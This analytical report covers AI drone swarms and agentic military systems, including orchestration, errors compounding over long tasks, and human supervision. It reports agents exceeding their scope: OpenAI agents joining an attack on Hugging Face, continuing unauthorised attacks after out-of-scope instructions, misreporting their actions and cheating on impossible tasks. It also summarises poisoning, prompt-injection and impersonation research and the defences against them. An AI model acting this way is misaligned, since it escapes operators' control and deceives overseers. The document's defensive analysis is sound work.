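Fixed rules work less well against an opponent who manoeuvres in response. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a group of drones by trial and error, extending the method used in jammers that learn. Each drone has a policy, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into an action, and the whole team receives a reward for the result.

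Learning in a group is harder than learning alone because the teammates are changing too. An action that worked in earlier trials may fail once a teammate adopts a different policy. A shared reward also doesn't show how much each drone contributed. If four drones find eight vehicles, each receives a reward of 8, even if one of them only circled an empty field. Some methods therefore estimate how many vehicles the team would have found if that drone had acted differently, and give it no credit if the answer is still eight.

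Developers often train the drones centrally and let them act separately. During training, an additional network called a critic receives the state of the entire simulated battlefield and estimates the value of the drones' actions. In flight, the drones operate without the critic and use only their own sensors and whatever messages reach them.

A policy can only learn from the conditions in its simulator. Suppose two drones fly towards each other, each at 20 metres a second, and their position messages arrive 0.2 seconds late. Each drone knows its own current position, but the position it has for the other is 4 metres off. A policy that learned to pass 3 metres from its neighbour in a simulator with instant messages could cause a collision. A simulator may also leave out the air that propellers push onto aircraft below, or the way batteries weaken in the cold. Drones respond to their neighbours'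 movements, so one drone's small error can spread through the group.

The software may also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation, such as a pursuer that always turns left. Developers can vary the wind, delays and lost messages between training runs, which usually makes the policy more robust. However, this only prepares it for the variations they thought to include, and a real opponent will look for others.

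A striking recent result shows how hard simulations are to interpret. DroneXL (2026) describes a paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University, published in May 2026 in China's leading aeronautics journal. The team reports that its simulated swarm kept hunting, with a 100% kill rate, after an opponent jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. The method, Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning, appears to represent drones and other objects as points in a network and track how their relations change.

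DroneXL is sceptical of the 100% success rate, with good reason. Even 100 successes in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% in the simulator. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show whether the simulated jamming or the targets' evasive movements were realistic.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, engineers at Beihang University in Beijing trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks select prey, and trained attacking drones to dodge as doves do. In a test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

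The newspaper describes the project as a way to simulate clashes between swarms, so the test was probably a computer simulation. Two drones flying towards each other at 20 metres a second each would close only 212 metres in 5.3 seconds, so the sides must have started close together or moved faster than a typical small drone. The time mostly reflects those conditions, and the result is little guide to how the hawks would do against attackers that didn't behave like doves.

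Swarms of real aircraft had met years earlier. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes a friendly encounter between its own swarm and one from the Naval Postgraduate School over a military site in California. Such a flight tests the combined effects of radios, sensors and weather, which a simulation only approximates. Progress with larger aircraft has been slower. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that DARPA's AI-flown fighters are still flying singly, with group flights to follow.

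### From a spoken order to machine tasks

Commanders give orders in sentences, while allocation software works with coordinates, scores and time limits. A language model can convert an order such as "Watch the bridge and the junction until dawn, bridge first, and keep away from the village" into a form the software can use.

| Phrase | Possible machine version | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| "the bridge" | A pair of coordinates | The map shows two bridges |
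| "until dawn" | An end time of 05:40 | The drones' clocks use another time zone |
| "bridge first" | A higher score for the bridge | The officer meant first in time |
| "keep away from the village" | A no-fly area with a 500-metre margin | The model guessed the margin |

Conventional software can then allocate the tasks and fly the aircraft. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes studies of a similar arrangement for underwater vehicles, in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory agent that generates tasks and assigns roles. Products such as Anduril's Lattice already combine sensor data and let operators give vehicles high-level tasks, though not mainly through ordinary language.

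Translation can still change what the drones do. In the earlier example, the best assignment sends A to the junction and B to the bridge. If the model interprets "bridge first" by doubling both drones' scores for the bridge, that assignment still wins, by 22 to 21. If it multiplies them by four, sending A to the bridge and B to the junction wins by 39 to 38. The officer gave no number, so the model's choice of weight decides where each drone goes. Showing the converted order on a map before the drones move would reveal a wrong bridge or no-fly area, but a poorly chosen weight is harder to notice.

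### The Pentagon's $100 million competition

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy launched a prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes this as a software layer that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into actions by many kinds of vehicle. Frank Donovan, the general who then directed the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and then had to pass each of a series of increasingly difficult sprints to enter the next. DIU offered up to $100 million in awards and promised successful companies immediate follow-on contracts.

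The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports a five-phase, six-month plan that runs from software development to real-world testing. The later phases include finding targets and, ultimately, engaging them. SpaceX and xAI were taking part in the whole project. OpenAI was supporting another entrant, Applied Intuition, but limited the use of OpenAI technology to functions such as voice control.

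Several defence officials told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control the drones' behaviour. This would keep an error-prone model away from flight and weapons, and engineers could test the conventional software below it separately. But a model that selects the coordinates, the scores and the no-fly margin still shapes the behaviour that other software carries out. The restriction would be more effective if the officials also specified which values a model may fill in and which an operator must enter or confirm.

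The department announced on 19 November that it had "advanced" the orchestrator, software that it says lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles.

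The announcement does not include a winner, error rates or the number of vehicles. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge is complete, so the competition has run past its planned six months. The orchestrator has therefore been tested, but the results are unknown. The phrase "a single operator" also does not specify how many drones one person can supervise.

A single operator could also direct a fleet without swarming, if one orchestrator gives every vehicle its orders. The department's criteria concern how well people can task and understand the fleet, so a company might do well with either a central design or a swarm.

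### DARPA's decentralised teams

DARPA is trying to remove the central orchestrator. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) gives the practical reason: uncrewed weapons need many people, and the Pentagon wants a few operators to direct far more machines. DARPA's programme description, *DICE* (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence), calls for agents that form teams by communicating directly with one another, keep working when some fail, and stay aligned with the commander's intent.

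The programme combines all the methods described so far. Jha (2026), in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, lists distributed auctions, multi-agent reinforcement learning and Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus among the candidate approaches. A second part of the work would control each agent's reasoning so that it keeps to its role. Susmit Jha, who manages the programme, presented these provisional targets to prospective bidders in May:

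| | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Interaction steps | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, harmless faults | 20%, Byzantine | 33% |
| Growth of recovery time with the number of agents, N | N² | N log N | N |

Doubling the number of agents could quadruple the time the group needs to regain its original success rate under the first recovery target, but would only double that time under the last. The 33% target is very ambitious because it is at the classical limit for Byzantine agreement if those agents are actively deceptive. Jha also acknowledges that existing decentralised methods have scaled only to a limited degree, and on simple missions.

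Jha's case for outside control rests partly on weak evidence. He cites data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a sign that an isolated, self-evolving collective will drift from its purpose. Over 14 days, more than 100,000 agents posted there, but 56.4% of posts drew no interaction. The same slide lists 54.8% of active agents as human-influenced and only 15.3% as autonomous. Moltbook was therefore far from isolated, and the drift could have come partly from its human users.

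The programme's experiments could provide a comparison missing from the public evidence on command architectures. Jha plans contests between decentralised and centrally orchestrated teams, measuring mission success as the groups grow and the time they take to recover from failures. DARPA says in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) that it expects statistical guarantees rather than identical behaviour each time. A commander might learn, for example, that 95% of missions succeed, but still be unable to predict the route or division of tasks in the next one.

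DICE's results will have limited bearing on drones facing jamming. DARPA has excluded experiments with physical platforms and is concerned with attacks on the agents' models and information rather than on the underlying network. The agency tests real vehicles in other programmes, including the ground vehicles at Fort Knox. Tom's Hardware reports that an operator sent the Fort Knox vehicles to an area after receiving a tip and satellite images, and that DARPA scheduled further tests with serving soldiers for December. DICE is still at the proposal stage, with work planned through the 2029 fiscal year.

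### How much swarming has occurred in combat

Public evidence suggests that the drones in most large attacks of the Ukraine war did not coordinate with one another, so these attacks were not swarms. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in trucks, President Volodymyr Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators took part. Russia's nightly waves of long-range drones mostly follow routes that crews load before launch. The software that guides a Ukrainian drone through jamming over the last few hundred metres to its target usually controls only that drone.

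The evidence for small groups is better. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported in September that AI-powered swarms had entered the battlefield. In the Ukrainian attacks it described, a typical group had three drones, one for observation and two with small bombs. Software from the company Swarmer let the drones set the timing of each strike among themselves. An officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times.

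This only just meets the definition. Coordinating the timing of an attack among three drones requires little of the mathematics that makes a group of 100 difficult to coordinate. The account also comes from people who use or sell the software, and no independent record shows how often the drones changed the plan in flight. Earlier, in 2021, Israeli forces reportedly used a coordinated group of small drones over Gaza, but few details are public.

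One argument for larger swarms is that they could help counter jamming. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents them as a way around an enemy who blocks the signals between drones and pilots. It describes an experiment near Copehill Down in England in which three nations flew real missions to test how their systems shared data. The free-space formula partly supports the argument about jamming. It gives a jamming-to-signal ratio of 0.01 for two drones 100 metres apart and a jammer of equal power 1 km away, so the short link between the drones should survive when a link to a distant operator would fail. This advantage shrinks as the drones spread out or approach the jammer.

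Cost is an argument against larger swarms. Every expendable aircraft needs a suitable radio and computer, and cheap guidance software that involves no coordination can already provide much of the gain in strike success. A swarm is easier to justify when the task requires several aircraft, such as locating a transmitter from different directions or intercepting a group of incoming drones.

Swarmer has announced a project of the second kind. Defense Daily's *Swarmer Leads Ukrainian Team Developing Counter-Unmanned Systems Platform* reports that the company will combine technology from three Ukrainian firms in a container that launches swarms against enemy drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles. The team promises to defeat drones at 1/400th of the cost of a Patriot missile, or roughly $10,000 if a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Interceptor drones and guns would be a fairer comparison,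 because Patriot is an expensive way to stop a small drone.

China has shown larger systems, although it has not used them in war. The Wall Street Journal describes state television footage from 2024 of a truck that can launch 48 fixed-wing drones, with several trucks said to support swarms of up to 200. In March 2026 the state broadcaster showed a newer system, Atlas, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports a warning from the state electronics company CETC that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and that survivability, situational awareness and decision-making matter more than the number of drones.

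Some Ukrainian units probably now carry out coordinated attacks with a few drones routinely, but no public evidence shows a large swarm dividing up tasks and adapting to losses in combat. Flight logs could confirm a claim that one had done so by showing that the remaining drones took over a lost drone's task without an operator reassigning it.

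## How errors build up and how an opponent can cause them

An agentic system can fail without enemy action when mistakes accumulate over a long task or its goal gradually shifts. An opponent can also cause failures with false signals, corrupted records, hidden instructions or a hostile agent that poses as a friendly one.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing the task is *pⁿ*. For 20 steps, that is 82% if each step is 99% reliable and 36% if each is 95% reliable. With 50 steps at 95% reliability, the task would succeed 8% of the time.

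The formula can underestimate how often missions succeed. If the software loads an outdated map in 5% of missions and otherwise makes no mistakes, 95% of missions succeed however many steps they have. The errors all occur in the other 5%, where every step that uses the map goes wrong. A drone can also recover from some errors, as when it misjudges its position and gets a better fix a second later.

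Checks and retries can improve the odds much more. The table takes the 20 steps at 95% and adds a check after each one, with one retry if the check detects a failure. It assumes the check raises no false alarms.

| Failures the check detects | Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

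These gains require the time and means to repeat a step. Software can easily recalculate a route, but a drone that takes an unusable photograph of a hillside may already have alerted the people below, and a munition can explode only once. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that rereads the same inaccurate map will probably repeat its error, and a checker that runs on the same model may accept the error.

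Some evidence suggests that real agents roughly follow the formula. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined published results on software and research tasks and found that they fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a minute. Newer AI models can handle much longer tasks, which increases all of these times. But if the pattern still holds, a commander who needs 99% reliability has to assign tasks about 1/70 as long as those the agent completes half the time. Ord's analysis covers only one set of tasks, and good checks could change the ratio.

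Braga and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents that did well on short tasks did much worse as tasks grew longer. The causes included bad plans, forgotten context and accumulated mistakes. For their Brazilian design, they recommend intermediate checks and a limit on how long an agent may work without supervision.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Errors can also look more certain as they pass between agents. Suppose a data agent gives an 80% chance that an object on a hillside is a missile launcher. An analysis agent gives an 80% chance that such a launcher is operational, and a third agent gives an 80% chance that it hasn't moved since the photograph. The chance that all three judgements are correct is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each agent passes on only its most likely answer, the decision agent receives "operational launcher at this position" with no sign of doubt, and may build a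 strike option on it.

According to Richard and colleagues, an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. The studies they review suggest that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. In a simple chain, the decision agent receives only the last summary. If it can also open the original photograph, it has some chance of detecting the mistake. Adding agents doesn't help if they all read the same summary.

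Human staffs catch some of these mistakes when they talk to each other. For example, a question from the logistics section may expose a wrong assumption in an intelligence officer's report. When an orchestrator merges the reports instead, that informal check disappears unless designers replace it.

A validation agent could inspect each message before another agent uses it and record where its contents came from. Richard and colleagues point out that such a check catches malformed or out-of-range values but not a well-formed message that is wrong. It would reject a position in the wrong hemisphere but accept a fuel truck labelled "launcher". Passing on the label's probability and a link to the original evidence would help more with the mislabelled truck, if the probability is reasonably accurate. Using models from different suppliers also makes an agent and its checker less likely to make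 the same mistake, although two models can still learn the same mistake from similar training data.

### Stored memory and drifting goals

An agent with stored memory can behave differently on Friday than on Monday even though nobody has updated its software. Researchers can isolate this effect by changing only the contents of the memory and comparing the agent with a copy that has no memory. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind that traced differences in an agent's behaviour to what it had accumulated in memory.

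An agent's memory can make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an aircrew reports that the contact labelled "tanker" on the maritime chart is a hospital ship. An officer corrects the chart, but one planning agent has already stored a summary that mentions a tanker, and another has inferred that a fuel convoy is forming. A drone may still be searching for the rest of the convoy. Many current designs can keep both old and new entries with no rule for which one to use. Some harm may occur before every copy of the error is corrected.

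If software records the origin of each item it stores in an agent's memory, it can later trace what depends on a false entry. Few systems seem to do this, and the links are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Restoring the memory to an earlier state is simpler, but it also discards everything useful the agent has learned since.

An agent can also undergo goal drift, gradually moving from its assigned objective to a different one. The maritime agent, for example, might start to treat a low number of unidentified contacts as the sign of a good chart. It could then reduce that number by giving every doubtful contact a probable label, which would make the chart worse.

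In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards a competing one over long runs. The best agent kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. More recent work that Richard and colleagues review found that many leading models break constraints under pressure to achieve a result, and that newer generations are not reliably better.

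Drift is hard to detect in a military headquarters because priorities are supposed to change. A planning agent might move surveillance from a port to a railway because new intelligence justifies it, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The order to the drones is the same in both cases, and subordinate units may rearrange their tasks to match. Braga and colleagues propose comparing each action with the authorised objective and sending deviations to a person for review. That requires a measure of drift, and Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures but no accepted standard.

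### Acting outside the authorised scope

An agent can keep the right goal and still take steps that nobody authorised. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from two AI safety organisations found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a July test, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, some after reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, and the researchers used AI to analyse the records. The rogue agents' reasoning often swayed that analysis, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In September, OpenAI abandoned the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model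 did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within scope and authorisation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

Tests of an earlier model show that a written limit may not be enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cyber exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued even after being instructed that anything not on a list was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may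 have behaved differently because it could tell it was in a simulation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the released product behaves.

Such behaviour is not limited to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May 2026 report drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble. But even a low rate would matter at scale. If one task in 1,000 led to an unauthorised action, a force whose agents completed 10,000 tasks a day would face about ten such actions daily.

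These cases matter for military systems because armed forces use commercial models and want them to overcome obstacles. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to balance an agent's persistence against its limits. A military buyer faces the same problem with an agent that has to keep working under jamming. Some tasks in the July test were also unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given such tasks. Agents in war can also be given impossible tasks, such as finding a launcher in an area that contains none.

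The rates and the particular actions are much less likely to carry over. The agents in these cases had extensive access to computers and were working on hacking exercises, whereas a reconnaissance agent with ten fixed tools has far fewer ways to exceed its authority. A closed military network may also remove routes to outside systems, although the July test shows that developers can wrongly believe their agents are isolated. No public evidence shows a fielded military agent behaving like this, but that is only mildly reassuring because armed forces would have good reasons to keep such an incident secret.

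### Decoys and false signals

An opponent can attack an information system by feeding its sensors false data. In June 2021, signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS) showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa, USNI News reported at the time. AIS does not verify who sent a message, so a position report can be false. The agent that keeps the maritime chart could accept a false report and pass it to other agents within seconds.

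Deception can also be very simple. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes eight Marines who tried to get past a detector trained on people walking. Some somersaulted, others hid under a cardboard box, and the detector missed them all. One anecdote is weak evidence about current detectors, but it shows why a detector that works well on ordinary behaviour may fail against people trying to evade it.

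Agents that direct sensors add another weakness, because an opponent can influence where they look. If ground vibrations make an agent turn its best camera towards a valley, a few cheap devices that shake the ground could keep the camera there while vehicles move elsewhere. Each of the agent's decisions might look reasonable by itself. Reserving some sensor time for low-priority places would limit the damage and also reduce the agent's own bias.

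The main defence is an independent sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. The webcams exposed the false ship positions because whoever faked the radio messages had not also faked the view of the harbour. An opponent can build decoys that fool several sensors at once, as in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, but each added feature makes them more expensive. Varying which sensor performs the second check also makes deception harder, because the opponent has to prepare for all of them.

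### Corrupted training and reference data

Data poisoning means placing false or harmful material in the data that a model learns from or consults. It can happen months before a mission, and the software may behave normally until it receives a particular input.

An opponent may need very little bad training data to compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 harmful documents were enough to install a hidden response in all of them, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This undermines the assumption that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of bad data. However, the hidden response in the main experiment was only to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared,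 so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a model mislabel targets in a way that helps an opponent.

Reference data is often an easier target because many agents look up documents before they answer, so an attacker can change their answers without retraining the model. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave their chosen answer about 90% of the time. They tested several defences and found them insufficient. Accidental errors can have a similar effect, as with the outdated military label on the school in Minab.

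Restricting who can write to the reference library blocks the most direct way for an opponent to corrupt it. Braga and colleagues would have their agents consult a vetted collection of doctrine and technical specifications. This is practical for material that changes slowly, but much less so for intelligence, most of which comes from sources the agent's side does not control. Digital signatures can show who supplied a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is true, so an agent still needs a second source for anything important.

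### Instructions hidden in collected material

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of input, and can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. AI agents that analyze intelligence are especially exposed because they read captured papers, intercepted messages and public posts, some of which an opponent may have written to manipulate them. A conventional program that checks the format of such a document would not detect the planted instruction.

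Qiusi Zhan and colleagues measured the problem in *InjecAgent* (2024). They combined 17 ordinary requests, each of which required an agent to read outside material, with 62 hidden instructions to harm the user or steal private data. This gave 1,054 simulated cases. An agent running GPT-4 carried out the hidden instruction in 24% of cases, and more forceful wording almost doubled that figure. Developers have since trained newer models to resist such instructions.

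An opponent will also adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adjusted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An opponent needs to succeed only once. If a filter stops 97% of attempts and its errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will get through.

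Separating privileges is a sounder approach because it does not depend on recognising the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the outside material but has no tools. It can fill in a value, such as a date or a name, but cannot add a step to the plan. Ordinary software checks where each value came from before a tool uses it. In a standard test, the system solved 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an unprotected version.

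That is a modest loss for office work, but the loss would probably be greater in reconnaissance. A scouting agent is useful because it changes its plan in response to what it finds, and this design restricts that. The design also doesn't check the facts that go into the plan, so a false position in a captured document would still reach the commander.

### Agents that impersonate other agents

Braga and colleagues warn that attacks on systems whose agents communicate can succeed up to 100% of the time without adequate safeguards. Their figure comes from *A2ASecBench* by Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), which tested civilian software. The researchers built travel, healthcare and finance versions of a system from the official sample code for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different developers find one another and exchange tasks. In each version, a host agent passed users' requests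 to three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In this protocol, each agent publishes a card that lists its identity, address and abilities. In the impersonation test, models had to pick the genuine card from a set that also contained ten imitations. Averaged over several models, the failure rate was about 82%, only slightly better than the 91% expected from random choice. The rate also depends on the number of imitations, since with only one, random choice would fail half the time.

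The other attacks succeeded in every trial. The researchers then repeated four of them after adding a commercial guardrail, which screens traffic between the user and the system.

| Attack | Success without the guardrail | Success with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another agent's identity | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Concealing what an agent can do | 100% | Not tested |
| Filling the system with unfinished tasks | 100% | 85–91% |
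| Trapping agents in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Reaching restricted data through a trusted agent | 100% | 23–48% |
| Hiding active code in a returned document | 100% | 91–94% |

The 100% figure therefore does not apply to identity imitation, the simplest form of impersonation. It also reflects fairly easy conditions. Sample code exists to show developers how a protocol works, and a hidden-code attack counted as successful once the document reached the receiving agent, whether or not the code would have run. The results show that the system had no checks for these attacks, but they do not measure how well a protected military network would resist them.

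The guardrail helped most when a request contained an obvious warning sign, such as an internal address. It helped much less against attacks that exploit how agents hand tasks to one another. Li and colleagues recommend cryptographic proof of each agent's identity and abilities but did not test it. Evidence on defences is generally limited in this field. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, identified 44 works mainly about evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or a failure, but only 16 also tested a defence.

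The evidence for authenticating messages is older and stronger. Lamport, Shostak and Pease also proved in their 1982 paper that the one-third limit on deceptive members disappears if every member can sign its messages, nobody can forge a signature, and messages still get through. Signatures would also have defeated the imitation cards, because the receiving agent could have checked them with ordinary software instead of relying on a language model to judge which card looked right.

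A signature proves only that a message came from the holder of a key. If an opponent captures a drone, its messages may still carry a valid signature until someone revokes the key. An agent with a genuine identity can also have undisclosed abilities. In the experiment, one such agent reduced the system's score on ordinary healthcare tasks from 0.87 to 0.60. A system therefore needs both authentication and limits on what each accepted agent may do.

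### Limits outside the model

A fixed limit works even when the model has misread its orders or accepted a false message. Ordinary software checks each action the model proposes before it becomes a command to a tool, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. A rule might forbid flying beyond a boundary, transmitting on a reserved frequency or releasing a weapon without a person's approval. Because the check does not depend on the model's reasoning, a persuasive argument or a hidden instruction cannot change it.

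Ramos Silva and Burke's geofence, for example, had no failures in 110 trials, which is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be almost 3%. Richard and colleagues describe designs that go further. Engineers prove mathematically before deployment that a policy has certain properties, and each action is then compared with that policy. The slow work of proving is finished before the mission, and the comparison can be quick.

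Designers also have to consider what agents can do together. Suppose one agent can read the positions of friendly units but cannot send messages outside the network, and another can send such messages but cannot read the positions. Neither can leak the positions alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated a related effect in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Richard and colleagues report that a combination of two models produced unsafe output 43% of the time, although each alone did so less than 3% of the time. The software therefore has to track where sensitive information goes, as well as apply rules to each agent.

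Fixed limits work best for things engineers can state exactly, such as a boundary or a frequency. They cannot be used to determine whether a truck is a launcher or whether a new plan still serves the commander's intent. They can also block a necessary action, such as a detour through a closed area to avoid a missile. An operator in contact with the drone can grant an exception, but a drone that has lost its link can only follow the limits it took off with.

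## What a human supervisor can and cannot control

People supervise agentic systems by approving actions, vetoing them or setting limits in advance. Each method fails under different conditions, and having a person present does not guarantee that any of them works.

### What supervision requires

Suppose software proposes that a drone strike a truck it has identified as a missile launcher. An officer who supervises that decision needs five things:

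- Information: the images and reports behind the label, including any that contradict it.
- Time: enough to examine them before the drone acts.
- Understanding: a working idea of what the software will do next and where it tends to be wrong.
- Authority: the right to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.
- A means to stop: a command that reaches the drone and takes effect before the strike.

This list largely follows Richard and colleagues, who add that one person must not have too much to supervise. Authority is easy to overlook. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, columnist Joey Gagnard asks what happens to a commander who ignores the software's advice and then loses. Punishing that commander would encourage others to follow the software blindly.

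The five conditions apply differently depending on the supervisor's role.

| | Approves each action | Can only veto | Sets limits before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence for this action | Signs that something is going wrong | What the area is likely to contain during the mission |
| Time | As long as the drone can wait | From the warning until the action | Hours or days |
| Understanding | Whether this recommendation is sound | What the system will do next | How the system behaves in unfamiliar situations |
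| Authority | To refuse a proposal | To interrupt a mission under way | To restrict or cancel the mission |
| Means to stop | Withhold approval | A working link | Rules stored on the aircraft |
| If the supervisor does nothing | No action | The action goes ahead | The system acts within its limits |

The last row matters most when people are busy. Suppose an officer responds in time to 90% of proposals. If the system needs approval to act, it doesn't carry out the other 10%, so the force loses some useful actions. If the officer only has a veto, the system carries out that 10%, including any actions the officer would have stopped.

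Using a veto well is also harder than it appears. Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues shows that more automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. In studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of a successful takeover, often more important than experience.

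### A time budget for 50 drones

If 50 drones each ask for one decision every five minutes, one operator receives 50 requests in 300 seconds:

time per decision = operators × 300 seconds ÷ requests in five minutes

This gives the operator six seconds per decision, with no breaks. That is probably enough time to read a short request and press a key, but not to study the image the request is based on.

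Requests also don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the operator takes five seconds on average to handle each one, with similar random variation, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 25 seconds before the operator looks at a request. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 500 metres in that time. If the operator averages six seconds or more, the queue keeps growing.

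| Arrangement | Items for people every five minutes | Operators | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 50 requests | 1 | 6 seconds each |
| Batches of ten | 5 batches | 1 | 60 seconds per batch |
| Software settles 80% | 10 requests | 1 | 30 seconds each |
| More staff | 50 requests | 5 | 30 seconds each |
| Software settles 80%, more staff | 10 requests | 2 | 60 seconds each |

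Batching still leaves the operator an average of six seconds per request. It helps when the requests are related, such as those from ten drones searching the same valley, because the operator studies the map only once. However, if requests arrive every six seconds, the first in a batch of ten waits 54 seconds for the batch to fill. A mistake about the valley can also affect all ten decisions.

Delegating decisions to software gives the operator more time, but the operator no longer sees those decisions. If software settles 40 requests every five minutes and 5% of them should have gone to a person, 24 decisions an hour go without the human review they needed. Adding staff avoids that problem, but five trained operators cost more and have to coordinate, or two of them might approve strikes on the same truck.

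Designers can give an agent less autonomy when its actions could do more harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's civilian Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive websites, and refuses some high-risk tasks. A military system with similar limits might let drones adjust their own routes but require an operator to watch them near a border and approve each strike.

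Averages also hide surges in requests. A swarm that meets an air-defence unit might send 20 requests in 30 seconds, leaving 1.5 seconds for each when mistakes do the most harm. An opponent could cause this with decoys. The Singapore document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire human reviewers until they approve requests without reading them.

There is no fixed number of drones that one person can supervise. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies in DARPA's OFFSET programme showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

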